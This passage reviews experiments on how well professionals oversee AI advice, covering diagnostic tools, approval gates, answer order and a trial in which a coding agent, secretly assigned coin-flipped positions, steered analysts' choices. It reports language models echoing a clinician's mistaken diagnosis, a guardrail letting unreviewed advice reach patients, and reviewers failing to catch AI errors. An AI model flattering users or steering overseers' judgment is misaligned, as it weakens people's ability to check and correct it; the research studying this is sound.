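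Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The table covers the decisions in which either CORA or the physician working alone was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician first wrong: adopted CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer |
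|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The physicians in the bottom row accepted good advice about as often as they resisted bad advice, but their resistance depended heavily on how they judged the citations. They kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time when they saw no support for a wrong one, but gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought a citation supported the wrong one.

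The physicians had good reason to trust citations. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8 per cent of the rest. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues concluded that the physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from those that did establish it.

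The key figures rest on very few decisions. For 8 of 23, the confidence interval is 17.2 to 52.6 per cent. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have been more likely to find support in them. The study had no group that received CORA's answers without citations and none that reconsidered its answers without AI, so the design cannot show how much of the improvement came from the citations or even from CORA.

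Other experiments support the basic finding. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations at random. The recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Bokov and colleagues also cite Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Chanda and colleagues describe a radiology study in which heatmaps highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. They also cite a study in which members of the public trusted AI answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen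 ones.

Designers add citations and explanations so that a reviewer can check the AI's work. These results suggest that people often treat the presence of evidence as a substitute for checking it. An approval record that lists the evidence viewed could therefore be complete and accurate even for decisions in which that evidence misled the reviewer.

### Good advice that doctors left out

Doctors also fail to use correct advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They had conventional resources for two cases, a chat window with the language model GPT-5.4 for two, and any tools they liked for the other two, in an order that varied between physicians. Wu and colleagues scored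 the 606 plans for harmful steps and missing ones, using specialists' earlier ratings of the benefit and harm of thousands of possible actions. Severe errors counted most.

Plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI. But not everyone used it, and those who opened the chat window exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and their plans scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that, as a theoretical ceiling, physicians who added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Many of the omissions, by both the AI and the physicians, concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have considered part of the question.

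The study planted no errors, so it does not measure how often professionals catch them, but it does show what kind of mistakes the AI made. Wu and colleagues also tested 24 AI systems on their own. Depending on the system, the advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. An approval gate is poorly suited to catching omissions because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the screen, such as an urgent test missing from a plan that can look complete without it.

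### Does it matter if the average improves?

Patients may still be better off when professionals use these tools. Withholding CORA would have prevented the 23 new errors but kept the 110 old ones. The Spanish physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with their assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, makes the general point that a tool need not be infallible to be useful, and that the fair comparison is with what people achieve without it. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing for the patients in their cases carried a risk of severe harm 37 per cent of the time, more than following any of the AI systems they tested.

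This is a good argument for giving doctors the AI, but it leaves open whether the remaining errors are acceptable, because an average doesn't show which patients they affect. When an AI errs systematically, as it did in Jabbour's experiment, the new mistakes can repeatedly affect the same kind of patient while overall accuracy improves.

To show that human review helps, a study must compare the reviewed AI with the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate amount. But the combination did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and it did especially badly on decision-making tasks.

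Medical trials since then have mostly followed this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. According to Bokov and colleagues, it made no significant difference compared with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found much the same in a trial that varied the order of steps. Two meta-analyses from that year found that language models help clinicians on average, though the benefit varies widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

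The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. When CORA was wrong, the physicians still reached the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, a catch rate of 34 per cent. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right, a false override rate of about 10 per cent. In nearly all of these, the physician had started out wrong and did not take the advice. The physicians therefore made 128 errors with CORA's help, while CORA alone would have made 92.

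The catch rate of 34 per cent is much lower than the 64.6 per cent in the table because the higher figure covers only decisions in which the physician started with the right answer. In all of the other 44 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician also started out wrong and did not reach the right answer by the end. Even an alert reviewer has little chance of catching the AI's mistake if she does not know the answer.

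### Overruling a better diagnostician

Some AI systems now far outperform the doctors who would review them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who order tests and debate the diagnosis. The Korean news report *"Better than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026) gives the results. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for doctors with textbooks and internet search and 22 per cent for doctors without them. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

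Suppose one of those doctors could overrule MAI-DxO on the difficult cases, 17 per cent of which it got wrong. Even if she was right in every case it got wrong, the system would still be right in 79 per cent of the cases where only one of them was right. If she overruled it whenever she preferred her own diagnosis, she would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

CORA's advantage over the dermatology physicians was much smaller, but the same reasoning applied. In 219 decisions, either CORA or the physician was initially right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these, including 50 of the 75 in which the physicians saw no support for its answer in the citations. Physicians who always followed CORA would have got 171 right, and those who followed it only when a citation seemed to support it would have got 146. The physicians actually got 141 right.

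To override the AI, a reviewer in this position needs a reason beyond her own differing opinion to think it is wrong about this case, such as a sign she noticed when examining the patient or a test result the AI never received. Such reasons may be rare, and if they are, she should seldom change the outcome. A hospital that demanded frequent overrides as proof of human control would then give her more influence but get worse diagnoses.

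It is uncertain how often doctors will be in this position. The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were generalists, and Park cites the technology site TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, which went beyond published puzzles and included actual emergency cases from the same hospital. On those cases, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at stages from the first assessment to admission. But these studies compared AI with doctors, and did not test how well doctors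 review the AI's diagnoses.

An AI's agreement should not reassure a doctor if the AI has already read her reasoning, even if it is the stronger diagnostician. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of language models 61 published case records, along with notes from a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The models included the correct diagnosis less often than they did without the notes, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some newer models barely changed, but the others may repeat a doctor's theory back to her if she includes it when asking for a second opinion.

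### From test cases to routine work

The share of wrong advice in these experiments was often far higher than a hospital would tolerate, at 30 per cent in the main part of the mammography study and 50 per cent for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed recommendations. The results are therefore little help in estimating how many patients a working system would harm, and professionals may catch errors at a different rate in practice. Participants who see an error every few cases may become suspicious, while a radiologist whose tool fails once in a hundred scans may have stopped expecting errors.

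The settings were artificial in other ways. Chanda's physicians spent 20 to 30 minutes on exam-style questions, were told not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and never learned which of CORA's answers were right. On a ward, they could have ordered another test, asked a colleague or waited to see how the patient responded, and any of these might have exposed a wrong diagnosis. They would also have had less time, more interruptions and long experience with the tool. Some of these differences would raise the catch rate and others would lower it, and a laboratory study cannot show the net effect.

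*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help in real consultations with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier told the two sets apart little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But the comparison does not show whether doctors would have caught a wrong recommendation, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors were going to write anyway.

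## Experiments on the order of steps and on approval gates

In several of those experiments, doctors saw the AI's answer before they had settled on their own. Organisations can try to give the professional's judgement more effect on the outcome by making the professional answer first, offering evidence to explore instead of a recommendation, or adding approval gates. Researchers have tested all three changes, and the results are less consistent than the reasoning behind them would suggest.

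### The AI as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 doctors in the United States, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. In one group, 27 doctors entered each case into the system and read its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the system the case and their answers, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The system could also produce a table that set the doctor's diagnoses beside its own and criticised each one.

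Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Physicians who did not know where an answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Who answered | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before consulting the AI | 146 | 75% |
| The same doctors afterwards (AI second) | 146 | 82% |
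| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The abstract gives the AI's own accuracy as 90 per cent, which appears to be its median score. The 75 per cent baseline comes from the second group's first answers, so it is weaker than a separate control group would have been.

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 7.6 points in favor of AI-first order to 1.7 points in favor of human-first order, and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

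This does not mean that doctors contribute more when the AI goes first. The AI scored higher than the doctors did alone, so copying it more would have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI's ideas are more persuasive when doctors see them before finishing their own assessment. The trial had no planted errors, so it does not show which order would have better helped doctors resist bad advice.

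Another study shows that a good joint score is weak evidence of how much the human contributed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, scored 2,250 treatment strategies from 250 physicians against requirements that a panel of specialists had drawn up for each case. Physicians averaged about 66 points out of 100 with an AI's help and 53 without it. But the AI's own strategies scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians it had helped.

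A clear advantage of the human-first order is that it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before consulting the AI. Everett and colleagues found that doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. They could not count such changes in the AI-first group. A hospital that wants to measure its doctors' influence therefore needs them to record an answer first, at least on a sample of cases.

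In the trial, Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of cases where the AI had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3 per cent where it had not. Asking for a second opinion in this way therefore preserved the independence of the doctor's judgement but not the AI's. Lopez and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave models notes from a clinician who was mistaken.

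A workflow can prevent this more reliably than an instruction can. The software could send the AI only the case, store its answer, and then show the doctor and the AI each other's answers. A few doctors in the trial accidentally did nearly the same thing by pasting in the case without their own answers.

### A tool that stops working

Answering before seeing the AI's answer should matter most when the AI is badly wrong. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a trial of this situation, which the commentator Mark Neely (2026) summarises in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, and the other saw the AI's answer first.

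According to Neely, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. In the last block of cases, the group that answered before seeing the AI scored 52 per cent, and the group that saw the AI first scored 65 per cent.

Because the AI was wrong in every case in that block, a physician's accuracy there was also the share of AI errors she caught. A physician who approved everything would have scored zero. The physicians were right more often than not, so they were not simply approving the AI's answers, but they still let through four or five of every ten errors, which makes their review a poor safeguard.

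Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly. Physicians can reject many individual answers without concluding that the system has failed, perhaps because they see each disagreement as just another difficult case.

The 13-point disadvantage for answering first is less certain. With 48 physicians split between two groups, a gap of that size could arise by chance if individual scores varied widely, and Neely gives no confidence interval. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the last block, so physicians who had to answer first may have chosen a wrong answer from contradictory evidence and kept it. The failure was more abrupt than most real ones, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. The safest reading is that answering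 first did not protect the physicians from the failure, though whether it hurt them is less clear.

Recorded first answers could still help the hospital notice a failure that individual physicians miss. Suppose a case has two possible answers, a physician working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right with probability *r*, she will disagree with it in this share of cases:

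disagreement = 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)

Physicians and the AI disagree in 26 per cent of cases when the AI is 90 per cent reliable, 44 per cent when it is 60 per cent reliable, and 80 per cent when it is always wrong. Someone who compares their answers across hundreds of cases could see this increase without knowing the true diagnoses. If physicians see the AI's answer before giving their own, some of these disagreements disappear and can't be counted.

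The trial's researchers also favour controls at the level of the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. Neely adds that an organisation should plant known errors, measure how many its reviewers catch, and decide in advance when the machine must hand the case over.

### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing looked more promising in an earlier experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people recruited online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They analysed results from 199 participants. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it overlooked the high-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

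The experiment had six conditions, and each participant worked under two of them. One condition had no AI. In two others, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a statement of how confident the AI was. In the remaining three, which used cognitive forcing, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

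The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing reduced overreliance, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost on those meals by using the AI.

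Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, apparently because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the table, it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that loss separately, and it could partly reflect rounding or chance. But if both figures held at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. A hospital might still accept that if the AI's rare mistakes were much more dangerous than the extra mistakes people made.

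People did better when the AI was wrong if they trusted and liked the system less, so users may resist the designs that protect them best. The benefit of forcing also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy on the AI's errors from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy such thinking more. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

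Participants in the heart-sound trial faced a different problem, which may explain why its results differ from these. People who saw the AI's wrong suggestion about a meal could usually have done much better by ignoring it, since almost half of those working alone found the right ingredient. A delay, or having to answer first, prompted some of them to use an ability they had been neglecting. Thinking first helps much less when people cannot work out the answer, as happened to some physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. The contradictory cues in the heart-sound trial may have put many physicians in the same position.

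The meal experiment also left more room for improvement. When the suggestion was shown immediately, people caught only 8 per cent of the AI's errors, whereas physicians who saw the AI's answer first caught 65 per cent in the final heart-sound block. Paid online workers have little reason to check a suggestion carefully, so forcing may have corrected a lack of effort that was less common among the physicians.

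Buçinca and colleagues also did not show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is what makes the difference. Their main result combines three designs that did not differ significantly from one another, and only one required people to answer first. Waiting 30 seconds may work just as well. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that some earlier studies found less reliance on wrong recommendations when people answered first, while another found no significant difference in accuracy between answering before and after seeing the recommendation. People may also give up their first answer. In another experiment, analysts abandoned views they had already stated when an AI agent disagreed.

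### Leaving out the recommendation

A more drastic way to protect a person's judgement is never to show them what the AI would decide. In a hypothesis-driven design, the AI helps people examine the evidence for and against different possibilities but does not recommend one. Benk and Miller compared this with recommendation-driven designs in their word-puzzle experiment. Overall accuracy was similar, but recommendations led people to decide that a theme was present on less evidence.

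The shift was larger when an explanation accompanied the recommendation. It remained when people also had tools for exploring alternatives to the recommendation. An organisation therefore cannot assume that adding ways to check the AI's answer will cancel the effect of showing it.

In signal detection theory, a threshold of zero favours neither answer. In the statistical model, the baseline threshold was 1.16, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. For someone with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1, this would raise the share of real themes detected from about 25 to 37 per cent, and the share of absent themes wrongly reported from about 5 to 9 per cent. Such a change would be serious in Benk and Miller's motivating example, where an investigator must decide whether the evidence identifies a suspect.

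Participants completed ten training puzzles and then ten test puzzles. Those who received recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds between the two phases, but those who worked alone or only explored evidence did not. All groups became better at telling present themes from absent ones, and the group without recommendations improved most.

That independence took time, as people who explored evidence spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. They were no more accurate overall, so an employer interested only in accuracy would have little reason to pay for the extra time. The extra time is easier to justify if the organisation needs the person to act as an independent check or cannot tolerate a gradual change in the standard of evidence.

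### Three gates in a research workflow

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested approval gates in a workflow that produces social science papers. Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose questions, criticise the research design and draft the paper. Fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics, much as Tan's framework assigns calculations to established tools.

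In HLER, a human researcher has to approve the research question, the research design and, finally, publication. The software enforces this order, so she chooses the question before seeing any results and approves the design before seeing the final estimates. She therefore cannot adjust either decision to suit a finding she likes. Scientists try to achieve the same thing through pre-registration, publishing their plans before analysing the data.

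Zhu and colleagues compared this gated version with one that had no gates and let the model write the code for the data and statistics. They ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts then judged the results without knowing which version had produced them.

| Share of 100 runs | HLER | Unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible basis for a causal claim | 65% | 31% |
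| Text and results consistent | 78% | 29% |
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |

In HLER, 35 runs lacked a credible basis for their causal claim, but only 16 counted as critical failures. The numbers differ because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success at containing the problem if the researcher found a serious flaw and refused to approve publication. At least 19 runs therefore lacked a credible causal basis without counting as critical failures, presumably because someone stopped them.

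Treating refusals to publish as non-failures is a reasonable way to measure whether a gate stops bad papers from getting out. But the unconstrained version had no gate, so it could not benefit from this rule. A researcher who approved nothing would have a failure rate of zero. The fall in the failure rate from 72 to 16 per cent therefore combines better research with refusals to publish weak research. The share of runs without a credible causal basis fell less steeply, from 69 to 35 per cent.

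To separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more trials on two of the datasets. They counted these failures:

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With both kinds of code combined, failures fell from 21 of 40 runs without gates to 13 of 40 with them. With gated and ungated runs combined, failures fell from 23 of 40 with the model's code to 11 of 40 with fixed code. The fixed code made the larger difference and didn't depend on anyone's judgement. The drop with gates was in the expected direction, but with so few runs it could be due to chance, and some of it may again come from counting refusals as successes.

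Removing both the gates and the fixed code added more failures than the sum of removing each alone. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two safeguards strengthen each other, but if anything it suggests that they overlap, each partly making up for the absence of the other. Gates prevented five failures in 20 runs when the model wrote the code, but only three when the code was fixed. A difference of two runs is too small to show which interpretation is right.

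One run shows how fixed code and approval gates can work together. The system proposed testing whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with people in cities. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. The question passed the first gate, but the fixed code then found that the groups had been diverging before the scheme began. The language model's early drafts understated the problem. Further rounds of review showed how serious it was, and the researcher refused to approve publication. She had both the authority to stop the paper and a test result that did not depend on the model's account of its own work.

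In another run, the system used an advanced statistical method to study whether health insurance made older people use more outpatient care. People often joined the insurance scheme when they retired, and poor health can cause retirement, so the method could not separate cause from effect. The workflow did not solve this problem, but the final paper described an association between insurance and spending on outpatient care instead of claiming a causal effect.

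Zhu and colleagues found that a workflow with these gates let fewer bad papers through. They have no data on how long the researchers at the gates spent on each decision, what those researchers looked at, or whether different researchers would have agreed. The experiment therefore does not show how much scrutiny each approval involved, or whether the gates would still work if a researcher had to make fifty such decisions a day.

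The paper does offer a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide her attention. She can spend a share *λ* of it on the gate for one step and the rest on general supervision. In the model, the best share is

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χnψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces for the step, and *χ* describes how closely their quality clusters. *ψ_A* and *ψ_Z* measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general supervision, respectively. If *χ* and *ψ_A* are both 2 and *ψ_Z* is 4, she should give the gate about 80 per cent of her attention when there are five candidates and 35 per cent when there are two. With one candidate the share is zero, and the step should have no gate of its own.

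The exact shares depend on assumptions about how much effort it takes to coordinate the AI's work, and the experiment did not test them by varying anyone's attention. The model also predicts that oversight will help most where the AI is least familiar with the data. The results loosely fit this prediction. The gap between the two versions was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88 to 16 per cent. A search of the medical literature returned two results for that dataset and more than 18,000 for the UK Biobank, where failures fell from 64 to 12 per cent. But the experiment covered only four datasets, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code.

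### A gate between the AI and the patient

Google tested a gate that separates collecting information from giving advice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, a system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients. Their version, guardrailed AMIE, interviewed patients but was instructed not to diagnose them or recommend treatment. A second AI component screened each reply for individual advice and tried up to three times to remove any it found.

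After the interview, the system wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician could then read the conversation, edit the note and the message, and either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. She could do this whenever it suited her because she did not have to attend the interview.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each one with the AI, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restriction on advice. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether an AI or a person had conducted the interview.

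The AI kept to the restriction in 90 per cent of the 60 consultations and gave individual advice in the other six. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well, but the early-career physicians gave individual advice in 17. The restriction on the conversation was weaker than the gate on the written message because it depended on one AI component detecting advice in another's reply. Some patients therefore received advice that no physician had reviewed.

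Independent physicians rated the combined quality of the notes, edits and final decision favourably in 68.3 per cent of the AI's cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for the early-career physicians and 43.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing the AI's work took about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues caution that their design does not reproduce existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

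The reviewers approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. On average, they indicated that 40 per cent of the sections needed changes that were probably clinically relevant, so their approval was not simply automatic. They added advice to seek more urgent care, removed invented details and shortened the AI's long explanations.

But their edits rarely improved the diagnoses. According to the independent physicians, editing made the diagnosis better in four scenarios, made it worse in 13 and did not change its quality in 43. When the same reviewers edited the early-career physicians' work, they improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The AI's initial diagnoses were better, so the reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more good diagnoses to make worse. The effect on treatment plans was weaker. The independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision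 appropriate in only half of the AI's cases, most often because the reviewer had not edited the notes properly.

In this study, the reviewers had formal authority over every message and changed many of them, but this did not make the diagnoses more accurate. The order of steps may have contributed to this result. The gate kept the AI's diagnosis from the patient until a physician had approved it, but the physician saw that diagnosis on the same screen as the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues did not test a version in which the physician read the conversation and recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

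Even that version would have left the AI in charge of the interview. The AI covered more of the warning signs that examiners considered important than either human group did, but still only 64.2 per cent. A physician who later noticed a gap would have to contact the patient to ask the missing question.

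## Experiments on judgement calls with no single right answer

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch AI errors only if they know which recommendations were wrong, but much professional work is choosing between defensible options. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, who study how AI coding agents choose research methods, note that researchers who test the same hypothesis on the same data often use different methods and reach different conclusions. If an AI recommends one of those methods, the reviewer has no error to catch.

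A researcher cannot determine the reviewer's influence by counting how often she agrees with the AI either. She may have deferred to it, or she may have already preferred that method, much as many of the Spanish family physicians made the AI's mistakes without seeing its suggestions. A researcher can separate the two by choosing at random which of two reasonable options the AI favours. The AI's option will then match the one she would have chosen alone half the time on average, so agreement well above 50 per cent must come from the AI's influence.

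### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin published a trial of this kind, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in October 2026. They worked at or with Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that such an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

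The participants were 50 people who practise causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what effect an action had. Each spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, analysing data on a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40 per cent of them had enrolled. Its board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 per cent, but had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions each analyst had to make:

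| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms' levels directly, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
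| Recommendation | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know this, and none of them guessed.

They followed the agent's leaning 86 per cent of the time across the four analytical decisions. The table gives the four effects the researchers registered in their plan. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the agent's leaning made no difference.

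| Outcome | Effect of the agent's leaning | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a given option on the analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Choosing a given final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken on an analytical decision | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 86 per cent and the 72 points express the same result. On average, analysts chose an option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative. Provided nobody chose an option merely because the agent opposed it, about 72 per cent of the decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. In the remaining 28 per cent, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and half of those choices happened to agree with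 the agent. This measures actual influence about as directly as an experiment can, and the analysts had little of it, although they had full authority over every decision.

### How a harmless-looking choice settles the answer

The choice of productivity measure can determine whether a gain meets the board's threshold. Suppose a farm grows 5 tonnes of wheat per hectare at an operating cost of £1,000. The cooperative's advisers recommend more fertiliser, and the farm then grows 5.25 tonnes at a cost of £1,040. Yield per hectare has risen by 5 per cent, comfortably above the threshold, but yield per pound spent has risen by only about 1 per cent, well below it.

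Both measures are reasonable. An agent that favours yield per hectare can argue that land is the one thing a farmer cannot easily buy more of, while an agent that favours yield per pound spent can reply that anyone can grow more wheat by spending more money. An analyst who hears only one of these arguments may well find it convincing, and a reviewer who later checks her code and arithmetic will find no errors.

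The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, and chance could explain it. This is only mildly reassuring, because by the time the analysts reached that decision, their earlier choices had already produced an estimate on one side of the threshold or the other. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common of the two. An approval gate only at the final recommendation would therefore come after the agent had had most of its influence.

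### Persuasion or deference

The analysts may simply have been open to good arguments. Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7 per cent of the time when the agent agreed. Changing your mind after hearing an honest argument is not necessarily rubber-stamping, and a colleague who argued as well might have had the same effect.

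An equally honest case could be made for the other option, but the analysts rarely heard it. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. It stated its view first in 77 per cent of decisions, often before the analyst had formed one, and in 39 per cent of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even if every analyst responded sensibly to the argument she heard, a coin flip had decided which argument that was. The trial cannot show how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave this open.

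According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agronomist would presumably have had firmer views about what to measure.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so they could have adjusted it in light of early results. That hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline results. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and nobody's income depended on the answer.

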